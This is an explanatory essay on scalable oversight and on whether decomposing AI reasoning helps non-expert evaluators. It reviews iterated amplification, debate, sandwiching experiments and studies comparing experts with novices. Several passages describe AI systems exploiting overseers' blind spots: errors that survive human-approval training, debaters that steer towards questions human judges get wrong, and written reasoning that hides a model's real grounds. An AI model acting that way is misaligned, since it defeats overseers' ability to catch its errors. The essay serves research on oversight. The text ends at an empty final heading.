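# Does decomposition extend oversight if it mainly helps evaluators who are already experts?

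## What is decomposition meant to do for a human overseer?

Suppose a person with no training in chemistry has to judge whether an AI system answered a graduate-level chemistry question correctly. The question describes a molecule that contains a ketone and an ester (two common groupings of atoms), lists the reagents that a chemist adds to it, and offers four possible products. The system picks one and gives a page of reasons. The person can read every sentence but cannot tell sound reasons from wrong ones that use the same vocabulary. A fuller explanation would only add more chemistry that they cannot evaluate.

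If only this one answer were at stake, the overseer could ask a chemist. But AI companies also train their systems on human ratings, which pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters who cannot tell correct answers from convincing ones end up rewarding answers for being convincing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that under this pressure the remaining errors will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. And if a system ever knows more chemistry than any chemist, the overseer will have no human expert to consult.

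Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant making good use of limited human supervision, where the limit is mostly the supervisor's time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where the limit is the supervisor's ability. Work on decomposition mostly concerns ability, and in that sense scalable oversight covers methods for reliably supervising AI systems whose work people could not judge unaided. It is still largely a research programme. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in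 production.

Decomposition is one family of these methods. Somebody splits a question, solution or argument into smaller parts, which people or models then answer or check separately. The stopping rule in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) is to keep splitting until you reach a task that a person could reliably oversee. A part that nobody splits further is a leaf, and an overseer's leaf competence is how reliably they judge a single leaf.

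The chemistry question might be split into three parts. One is whether the first reagent, sodium borohydride, changes ketones while leaving esters alone, which the person can look up in a reference table. Another is whether the chain of atoms is the right length to close into a five-membered ring, which anyone can check by counting on the diagram. The third is which side of the molecule the reagent approaches from. Judging that takes a feel for how atoms crowd one another, which the person does not have, so either someone splits this part again or a chemist has to look at it. Much of the disagreement about decomposition is over how often hard questions leave a part like the third, which a layperson can't check.

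### Iterated amplification

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, starts from a thought experiment. A person with 100 assistants can do more than one alone, and each assistant could have 100 assistants of their own, and so on down. The question is which tasks such a hierarchy would still fail at if each member did only a small, mostly independent piece of the thinking.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the hierarchy into a training method called iterated amplification. It uses a person, H, and a model, X, that starts out untrained.

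1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help with it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion. The person reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model on the original question paired with that combined answer, so that it learns to produce alone what the person and the copies produced together.

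Then the next round begins with the improved model. At first the copies return nonsense, so the person can answer only questions simple enough to manage unaided. The model learns to imitate those answers. The copies can then handle the simple pieces of slightly harder questions, which lets the person answer those questions, and the model learns to imitate these answers too. The person and copies together stay slightly more capable than the model, which keeps learning to match them. If all goes well, the finished model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would have concluded. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers.

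In this procedure, the standard for a good answer to a hard question lies in how the person combines the subanswers, since there is no answer key to grade against. For example, a person comparing two designs for a city's transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and eventually into questions as narrow as the interest rate on the debt. When combining the answers, the person has to decide how much convenience is worth how much money, because none of the subanswers contains that judgment.

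The method rests on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than a single copy. The collaboration can be wasteful and still supply a useful training signal, as long as it helps somewhat. Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics that copies of a model would not have.

Their experiments were narrower, using five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many shuffles. The question of where an item lands after 40 shuffles can be split into where it lands after 20 and where an item starting from that place lands after another 20. Each split halves the number of shuffles until only single shuffles remain, which the model can look up. Models trained this way learned the puzzles almost as fast as models trained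 on the correct answers. They had to be supplied with only 6,000 to 24,000 worked decompositions per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The "person" in these experiments, however, was a hand-written program that always split the puzzle correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments showed that the training loop works when the splitting and combining are done correctly.

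### Three jobs for a person

The person in iterated amplification does quite different work from the non-chemist with the page of reasons. "Human oversight by decomposition" can mean any of three jobs, each requiring a different kind of competence.

One job for the overseer is to read the whole decomposed solution, with its subquestions, subanswers and conclusion, and judge whether the final answer is right. This is called displayed decomposition, and it is roughly what a chatbot user gets when the model shows its working. The layout helps the reader find the steps to check, but not judge whether they are true, and it helps even less with noticing what is absent. If a page of chemistry omits a side reaction that would consume the product, every sentence on it may be correct and the conclusion still wrong, and it takes a chemist to notice the omission. A reader therefore needs to be able to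 judge each step that matters, notice gaps, and see whether the steps support the conclusion. This takes less knowledge of the subject than solving the problem from scratch, but it still takes some.

Another job is checking a leaf, which is one part of the decomposed task. The person gets that part with whatever materials it needs, and need not know what it is for. For example, they might check whether a claim about sodium borohydride agrees with a table. The decomposition is distributed when different people or models each handle one part and nobody has to judge the whole. Checking a leaf requires only the competence to judge that leaf, which is the main reason to think decomposition could extend oversight beyond the overseer's own expertise.

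Checkers still need to be highly accurate on each leaf (a part that isn't broken down further), though. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a mathematical treatment of a person questioning a single model, distinguishes between errors where the check itself lets a false claim through and errors where the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both kinds add up across leaves. If an answer depends on five leaves, and a checker has an independent 95 percent chance of being right about each, the checker gets all five right only about 77 percent of the time. With twenty leaves, it's about 36 percent. Having several people check the same leaf helps if their mistakes are unrelated, but does little if they all find the same false claim plausible.

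Some of the smallest subtasks also remain hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the best-known oversight protocols assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on every subtask. In research into whether an AI system is safe, a subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to the behaviour of another, and experts disagree about such things. They still think decomposition is useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how far that holds for safety research.

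The remaining job is to split the question and combine the subanswers, which is what H does in iterated amplification. It requires knowing which subquestions bear on the answer, whether the list is complete, and what follows from the subanswers. This can be the hardest of the jobs even when every leaf question is trivial. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each offer evidence that a new model is safe. A reviewer might correctly judge each paper sound, but checking any single paper would not show whether all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work. If they do, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would, and a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

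Language models have a similar weakness. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Ofir Press and colleagues, in which a model that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the whole question wrong around 40 percent of the time. The models are old and the rate has surely changed, but the failure shows that combining answers to subquestions is a separate skill from answering them.

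Reppert and colleagues, who worked at Ought, had a human developer break a task into steps for a language model. The developer ran the model, found which step had failed, and repaired it, often by splitting it further. On the task of describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 percent on papers held back for testing. But the developer had the correct answers throughout development, and so could see which outputs were wrong and trace the error back. An overseer of work that nobody can judge has no correct answers to check against. The result is good evidence that decomposition can make a model more accurate, but it leaves largely open whether a person could find the right split without already knowing the correct answer.

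One scheme can give these jobs to different parties. A chemist might split the task and have laypeople answer the leaves, or a model might split and combine while a person checks a few leaves at random. So when an experiment finds that decomposition helped or failed to help a group of people, the finding applies first to the job those people were doing. Evidence that experts gain more than novices from reading laid-out reasoning needs a further argument before it applies to someone who only has to compare a claim with a table.

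### Reasoning that people can read and believe

A second motive for decomposition is to get faithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) may reach its answer on other grounds without mentioning them, in which case even a perfect reader can't check those grounds.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break questions into subquestions and answer each one in a fresh context that left out the original question. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model looks up each founding date separately and then compares them. This is meant to make a hint or bias in the original question less likely to influence the steps. To measure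 the effect, they planted mistakes in the written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on that reasoning. It changed on 9.6 percent of questions with an ordinary chain of thought and on 33.6 percent with the separated subquestions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with the chain of thought and by 9.2 with separation. Overall accuracy was lower with separation, at 81.8 percent compared with 86.0 percent for the chain of thought.

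These measurements all come from one Anthropic model from 2023. No human judge read the reasoning and tried to decide whether the answer was right, so the results cannot show that decomposed reasoning is easier for anyone to assess, expert or not. They support the more modest claim that a person who can judge the steps has better reason to think those steps matter to the answer.

### Putting human judges to the test

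Testing whether people can oversee work that is beyond them requires tasks that are too hard for the overseers but have known answers. In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group tries to get reliable work out of the model, such as sound medical advice, without any help from the experts. Afterwards, the experts supply the reference that researchers use to score the result. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first experiment of this kind, used an existing answer key in place of the experts, and most later studies have done the same.

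People can be non-experts for different reasons. A commenter on Cotra's post observed that one easy way to get people who cannot do a task is to take people who can and withhold some relevant facts, or give them too little time. That produces an information gap, where the judge lacks a text or fact that the AI has but could use it if shown it. The non-chemist has a skill gap, because they lack the knowledge or ability to assess the material even when they can see all of it.

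Two datasets stand for the two gaps in much of this research:

- QuALITY, by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), consists of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, and people who have read the text get 93.5 percent of them right.
- GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, consists of very difficult graduate-level science questions, meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine.

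A QuALITY judge who cannot see the story has an information gap that half an hour of reading would close. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that experiments with hidden texts are limited, because future AI systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read. They used two versions of GPQA, with language models as judges. In one, the judge and the AI systems arguing before it saw only the question. In the other, the arguing systems also had an article explaining the answer, which the judge could not see. For a human layperson, the second version might well combine an information gap with a skill gap, since someone who cannot follow the chemistry may not be able to follow the article either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)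 studies the skill gap more directly, with human judges who lack expertise in the subject.

The judge also sees different things under different protocols. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems or two people argue for opposing answers over several rounds, each attacking the other's claims, and the judge then picks an answer. In consultancy, a single AI system or person argues for one answer, which may be wrong, while the judge asks questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran every consultancy twice, once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so that a judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50 percent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this makes consultancy easy to beat, but it still resembles the ordinary situation in which a user gets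 one answer from one model.

Debate is related to decomposition because the opponents do the splitting. Each has a reason to steer the argument towards the weakest point in the other's case, and ideally the judge has to settle only that point. In theory, then, a debate judge is close to a leaf-checker for whom an adversary has chosen the leaf. In the experiments, the judge usually reads a whole transcript and chooses between two final answers, which is much closer to reading a full argument than to checking one leaf.

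Researchers often summarise the outcome of such an experiment as performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between unaided non-experts and experts that the assistance closes:

performance gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

Suppose non-chemists get 50 percent of a set of questions right alone and 68 percent with help, while chemists get 90 percent. The help closes 18 points of the 40-point gap, so the gap recovered is 0.45. A value of 0 means the help did nothing, 1 means it brought non-experts level with experts, and a negative value means it misled them. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Collin Burns and colleagues devised the measure in 2023 for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. Khan and colleagues applied it to judges.

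The number depends heavily on the experts' accuracy. If the chemists in the example had scored only 74 percent, the same 18-point improvement would give 0.75. A high figure can therefore come from very good assistance or from experts who were not far ahead to begin with, so it is worth asking for the three accuracies behind it each time.

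## Do people who know the subject gain more from seeing an AI's reasoning laid out?

A chemist reading the reasons for a chemistry answer can go straight to the step that looks wrong, which a non-chemist cannot do. Laid-out reasoning would presumably help the chemist more. This would be an expertise-dependent benefit, meaning that assistance helps people who could already judge the task more than people who could not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the detectability of errors and the overseer's capability to identify them among the factors that determine whether a person catches an AI system's mistakes.

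To test whether chemists do gain more, researchers would need chemists and non-chemists to judge answers both with and without the reasoning. Chemists will probably do better than non-chemists either way, so the thing to compare is how much each group improves. Suppose chemists judge 70 percent of answers correctly without the reasoning and 85 percent with it, while non-chemists get 50 percent right without it. If the chemists do gain more, the non-chemists' result could still take three forms:

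| Pattern | Non-chemists with the reasoning | Consequence for a lay overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts gain more | 55 percent correct | The reasoning still makes them a better judge |
| Only experts gain | 50 percent correct | The reasoning makes no difference to them |
| Novices are harmed | 40 percent correct | They would judge better without it |

None of the studies below ran this comparison with decomposed or step-by-step reasoning, and perhaps nobody has. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people decomposed solutions in a programming experiment, but asked them to repair the code. The belief that laid-out reasoning helps mainly experts is therefore an inference from studies of other kinds of explanation, of teams of people and AI, and of how professionals use AI agents. Those studies are some evidence that novices miss more of an AI system's errors than experts do, even with an explanation.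 They are much weaker evidence that novices gain less from the explanation, and one study of physicians suggests the opposite.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The closest study to a direct comparison predates chatbots that write out their reasoning. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 people predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83 percent of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. For each of 32 cases, participants in the main study made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and then made a final prediction.

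Some participants saw only the model's prediction. The others also got one of four kinds of explanation:

- which attributes matter most to the model in general;
- how much each attribute pushed this particular prediction up or down;
- similar cases from the past;
- what would have to be different about the case for the model to predict the opposite.

Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when its predictions were uncertain, and calibrate their trust, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Two of the four explanations improved trust calibration on the reoffending task, but none did on the forest task. In the later journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which covers three experiments, many explanations achieved none of the three aims on the unfamiliar task.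 The breakdown of how each attribute affected the prediction achieved more of these aims on the familiar task, even when the model was complex.

This looks like the pattern in which only experts gain, if the participants count as experts on reoffending, which is doubtful. Wang and Yin varied the task, not the person, and relied on participants' own reports of how much they knew. Someone can feel familiar with crime and still be bad at predicting reoffending. The two tasks may also differ in other ways that affect how useful an explanation is, such as how predictable the outcomes are. Also, none of the four explanations was a chain of reasoning, in which each step makes a claim the reader can try to check. A list of attribute weights, for example, describes how the model behaves instead.

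Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested a much larger difference in expertise. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland and showed them an image classifier's readings of handwritten digits. Half the digits were the ordinary ones that English speakers learn as children, and half were from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants first saw a standard version of each digit. Then, for each reading, they saw three similar examples from the classifier's training data as an explanation and rated how correct the reading was. The classifier had misread 9 of the 21 digits in each script.

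Participants almost always recognised correct readings of the familiar digits, and did so 90 percent of the time for Kannada. They identified 77 percent of the misreadings in the familiar script but only 43 percent in Kannada. In both scripts, they spent roughly 15 seconds on each misreading and rated the accompanying explanations about equally helpful. Someone who knows a script knows how far a digit can differ from the standard shape before it becomes another digit, and three examples evidently did not teach participants that.

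Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not improve people's accuracy at spotting misreadings in the unfamiliar script, but their comparison cannot quite show that, because every participant saw explanations. Without a group who judged Kannada digits unaided, we can't tell whether the examples raised accuracy to 43 percent, lowered it to that level or had no effect. The 34-point gap measures the difference familiarity makes when everyone has an explanation, not how much anyone gained from one. The study is therefore consistent with all three patterns, and also with novices gaining more than experts. An earlier experiment by Eoin Kenny and colleagues did include a group without explanations, but only for the familiar digits. In that experiment, the examples made people who knew the script well rate misreadings as slightly less wrong, although they still recognised them as errors.

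Other studies that Ford and Keane review are also suggestive. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf found that explanations raised experts' trust in a decision-support system but not non-experts' trust. This doesn't show that the experts judged any better, because the system may not have deserved more trust. Dikmen and Burns gave non-experts an investment task and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants who also received domain information explaining why each factor affects the decision made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice. This is more hopeful for lay overseers, since it suggests that they can be given some of the knowledge they lack along with the AI's output.

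### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Overseeing a highly capable system means having a weaker party check a stronger one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, highlights one task from the analysis, detecting fake reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and letting people make the final decision lowered that figure.

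A likely reason is that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it, which would be a problem for lay overseers. But Vaccaro and colleagues compare each human-AI pair with whichever member does better alone, so a person can improve a lot with the AI's help and the result still counts as a loss. For example, someone who scores 55 percent alone and 65 percent with an AI that scores 75 percent has gained ten points, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone. The analysis also compares tasks on which people are stronger or weaker than the AI, rather than experts and novices on the same task, and it does not isolate the effect of showing the AI's reasoning. The results are consistent with experts gaining more, but they do not establish it, and they do not support the stronger claim that only experts gain.

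The main contrary case comes from medicine. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 223 physicians diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. Of the physicians, 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read X-rays with little formal training in doing so. Every case came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, which the researchers attributed either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist. In some cases, the X-ray also had arrows pointing to the area on which the diagnosis was based.

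The arrows improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66 percent and radiologists' accuracy by 3.41 percent, though the radiologists' gain was not statistically significant. Non-radiologists reached 86.8 percent accuracy when the advice had arrows and was labelled as coming from an AI, close to the 88.0 percent that radiologists reached when the advice had no arrows and was labelled as coming from a human.

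This is weaker evidence than it looks that people with less expertise gain more. Gaube and colleagues report no test of whether the two groups' improvements differ, and a statistically significant improvement in only one group does not show that they do. The radiologists were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them substantially too. The non-radiologists were still physicians, with far more relevant knowledge than the non-chemist has of chemistry.

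The larger problem is that all the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues chose this to test an ideal case. They counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted all of it without looking at any X-rays would have scored 100 percent. The arrows may have helped non-radiologists see what was wrong with the patient, or may only have made them more willing to agree with the advice.

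The newer study by Gaube and colleagues included no wrong advice, so evidence on the effects of wrong advice has to come from elsewhere. In the team's previous experiment, which used the same cases but included some wrong advice, physicians often failed to dismiss it, and their accuracy fell. Gaube and colleagues expect that physicians in the newer study would have done the same with wrong advice. They also cite research in which case-by-case explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was incorrect. But neither of their own experiments showed physicians arrows pointing at the wrong part of an X-ray, which is the situation that matters most here.

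A study of skin diagnosis, as described by Digital Health Insights, comes closer to that situation. Researchers gave lay people and clinicians explanations written by a language model. The explanations often offered plausible reasoning based on ambiguous features of the image, and lay people tended to believe it. Clinicians were much more likely to resist an explanation that conflicted with their own judgement. AI assistance made the clinicians more accurate overall, but the explanations were not an especially helpful format for improving their diagnoses. This points towards the pattern in which explanations harm novices. It also suggests that the experts' advantage may come more from not being misled by an explanation than from learning from it.

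The X-ray and skin results are compatible. Suppose an explanation makes novices accept 6 more of every 100 correct pieces of advice and 6 more of every 100 incorrect ones. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, they gain 5.4 percentage points of accuracy from accepting more good advice and lose 0.6 from accepting more bad advice, for a net gain of 4.8. If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. In both cases novices catch fewer of the AI's errors, so an experiment that uses mostly correct advice can find that explanations improve novices' accuracy while making them worse overseers.

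### Reasoning shown in steps

Very little of this evidence involves the kind of reasoning that decomposition produces. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested such reasoning with 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, including an ordinary series of steps, a plan that the model then carried out, and a set of subproblems solved in order. The last is the purest form of displayed decomposition. The researchers kept only problems that the model had solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Participants had to say whether there was an error and where.

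| Format | Votes for most helpful overall | Errors noticed | Errors located, once a participant had picked out a step | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 11 of 50 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Plan, then steps | 13 of 50 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Subproblems | 11 of 50 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that participants preferred the planned and decomposed formats, while ordinary steps better supported error detection. The counts only partly support this. The plan narrowly won the overall vote and subproblems tied with ordinary steps, though 16 participants chose subproblems as the best format for evaluating a solution critically and only 6 chose ordinary steps. Participants noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, but with ordinary steps they were better at locating the error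 and raised fewer false alarms. The difference in locating errors is large compared with the planned format, but compared with subproblems, ordinary steps led to only a couple more errors located and three fewer false alarms. If those two formats were equally good, a gap in false alarms at least that big would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

The study cannot show who benefits, because Lim and colleagues did not measure expertise in the subjects of the problems. They asked six background questions, on topics such as programming and familiarity with AI, but did not break down the results by the answers. The participants noticed more than 90 percent of the planted errors in every format, so on these problems they were closer to the chemist than to the non-chemist. The result is still awkward for displayed decomposition, because readers who could follow the material got no clear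 benefit from seeing it divided into subproblems, and some of them began to see errors that weren't there.

Another experiment tested whether people can tell which steps matter to the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. They then asked 80 university graduates to pick the one of four earlier sentences that had influenced the later one. The graduates were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. More education or experience with AI made no difference.

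No group gained, so the result fits none of the three patterns, but it does suggest a limit to what subject knowledge can do. The maths was easy enough for educated adults to solve themselves, so knowing that a step is true is evidently not enough to work out whether the model depended on it. A chemist reading a page of chemistry may be better than other readers at judging the claims, but hardly better at working out how the model arrived at its answer.

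### How experts and novices work with an agent

Research on AI in the workplace is also unsettled about who benefits. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most, some in which it helped experts most, and some in which it slowed experts down. Most of this research measures the quantity and quality of people's work, but Ma and colleagues also looked at whether people understood what they had produced.

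In one study, 20 professionals at a large technology company spent half an hour on a data-science assignment, thinking aloud as they worked with an AI coding agent. Their task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a stand-in for that outcome. Left to itself, the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same variables it then used for prediction. The resulting model's high accuracy was meaningless because the model had already been given the information it was predicting. A reader can miss this flaw, known as label leakage, in a notebook that looks finished and professional.

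Ma and colleagues classed 8 participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on how they rated their own skills and experience. Four of the five people who began by exploring the data and decomposing the problem were experts, as were all four who reviewed the agent's work critically. Ten novices and three experts handed the implementation over to the agent. The people who decomposed the task finished much less of it, with notebooks 18 percent complete on average, against 82 percent for those who pasted the assignment into the agent. The decomposers' work was somewhat more valid, at 65 percent against 51 percent. Experts scored 51 percent on questions about what they had built and novices scored 22 percent, though three experts scored zero after leaving most of the work to the agent.

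These figures resemble the pattern in which experts gain more, but they describe what people chose to do. Nobody did the main task without the agent, so there is no baseline for measuring a gain. Decomposition may have helped the experts understand their work, or they may have decomposed the problem because they already understood it. Only one novice decomposed the problem, which is too few to show how decomposition affects novices. Participants also had to split up the problem themselves, which is a different task from reading reasoning that an AI has laid out.

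The leakage is the study's best test of whether expertise protects against a plausible error. Fifteen people got as far as building a model. Seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts built one with the flaw, and none of them noticed it. The experts' advantage on this error was therefore small, and in a group of fifteen it could easily be chance.

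## If mainly experts gain, does it follow that decomposition cannot reach beyond human competence?

Suppose the evidence were stronger, and laid-out reasoning really did help only people who know the subject. It would be tempting to conclude that decomposition fails exactly where people most want it, on tasks that no human can judge. The argument would run like this:

1. Seeing an AI's reasoning in steps makes people better judges of its answer only if they could already judge answers of that kind.
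2. It helps those people because they can tell a good step from a bad one, and it fails to help others because they cannot.
3. On a task beyond human competence, nobody could already judge the answer.
4. So nobody could tell a good step from a bad one either, and decomposition would help no one.

The argument assumes that only experts gain from decomposition. If experts merely gain more, novices still gain something, and the argument does not apply. Even if only experts gain, the conclusion needs another premise, missing from the list, that people who cannot judge the whole cannot judge its parts, however someone splits it.

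For many splits that is roughly right. A chemist will beat a non-chemist at most steps on a page of chemistry, but they will do equally well at counting the atoms in a ring. Similarly, a linear algebra proof that a certain kind of operator cannot exist might include the line λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which anyone who remembers school algebra can verify without knowing what an operator is. The last line, which says that the earlier ones together rule out the operator, does require some linear algebra.

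Studies of experts and novices can't settle whether the hidden premise holds, because they give both groups the same material. They can show how far apart the groups are on one decomposition of the reasoning, but not how the novices would do with a different one.

### A model of step-checking

Some simple arithmetic shows how much could depend on the cut. An overseer reads a series of arguments, half of them sound and half false, each with n steps. Every step of a sound argument is sound, and a false argument has exactly one flawed step. The overseer flags a flawed step with probability d and wrongly flags a sound step with probability f, and rejects any argument with at least one flag. Then:

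chance of accepting a sound argument = (1 − f)ⁿ

chance of rejecting a false argument = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

The second formula holds because a false argument gets through only if the overseer misses the flaw and also raises no false alarm on the other n − 1 steps. Here are three cases, with invented rates:

| Overseer | Steps | Flaws caught (d) | False alarms (f) | Sound arguments accepted | False arguments rejected | Overall accuracy |
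|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8 | 90% | 2% | 85% | 91% | 88% |
| Novice, same steps | 8 | 50% | 10% | 43% | 76% | 60% |
| Same novice, finer and easier steps | 16 | 85% | 1% | 85% | 87% | 86% |

The novice learns nothing about the subject between the second case and the third. An experiment that used only the eight-step version would show a large advantage for experts, but it would not show that the novice could never come close to matching them.

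The two formulas average out to a simpler one:

accuracy = ½ + ½ (d − f)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

The overseer does better than a coin toss only by flagging flawed steps more often than sound ones, and false alarms reduce that advantage with every extra step. Splitting therefore lowers accuracy unless it makes the steps easier to check. If the novice checks sixteen steps that are as hard as the original eight, accuracy falls from 60 to 54 percent. If the finer steps only help the novice catch flaws, accuracy is 58 percent, still below the original 60. If they only reduce false alarms, it rises to 71 percent. In this example, helping a layperson recognise sound steps matters more than helping them catch flawed ones. The students in Lim and colleagues' experiment raised slightly more false alarms with subproblems than with ordinary steps, which is weak evidence that presenting finer steps does not automatically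 reduce false alarms.

Long arguments are a problem even when the steps are easy. With 100 steps instead of 16, the same novice is right only 66 percent of the time. One remedy is to have several people check each step and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this with copies of a small language model on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Copies proposed the next move until one proposal was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

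pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When one vote in a thousand is wrong, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion. The twenty-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made them all without a mistake.

Requiring a three-vote lead would raise accuracy on 100-step arguments from 66 percent to over 99 for the novice with easy steps. It does much less for the novice with hard steps, who catches only half of the flaws, because voting cannot improve a 50 percent catch rate. Voting removes the false alarms, but half of the false arguments still get through, so accuracy stalls at about 75 percent. If each person caught only 40 percent of the flaws, the majority would usually miss them. A three-vote lead would still raise overall accuracy from 57 to 61 percent by removing false alarms, but the share of false arguments accepted would rise from 29 to 76 percent.

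### When the errors go together

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that one checker's mistake on a step doesn't make others more likely to get it wrong. Meyerson and colleagues found this nearly true of their puzzle. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took eighteen rounds of voting for no apparent reason, and they had to discard overlong and badly formatted responses, whose errors tended to coincide. People who check claims about chemistry or economics are likely to share more of their mistakes than the model's runs did.

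A worse problem is that the AI system influences which steps people see. The novice's 85 percent catch rate is an average over all flawed steps. As Bowkis and colleagues argue, training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. If the novice catches only 10 percent of the remaining flaws, accuracy on the sixteen-step arguments falls from 86 to 54 percent, and voting wouldn't help because most novices would miss the same flaws.

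*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, looks at the same problem in debate. Human judges may be wrong about very few of the questions that people normally ask, but debaters trained against them steer towards those few. Good results on ordinary questions therefore do not make the protocol safe. The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the human's answers on a small fixed fraction of questions. The claim then wins only if some argument for it would survive that many human errors, wherever they occur.

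However, as a commenter on the post points out, the few answers that matter to a hard question may all fit within the allowance. The attacker could then overturn every one of them, and even a true claim would lose. It is also unclear how to measure the human error rate on questions that have no answer key.

So the finding about experts is a weaker objection to decomposition than originally argued. It counts against displayed decomposition when the steps are hard, because a novice who reads the whole solution has to judge those steps as written. It counts against distributed decomposition only if the task cannot be split into steps that a non-expert can judge reliably, including the flawed steps that an AI system is most likely to produce.

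### Problems that may not split

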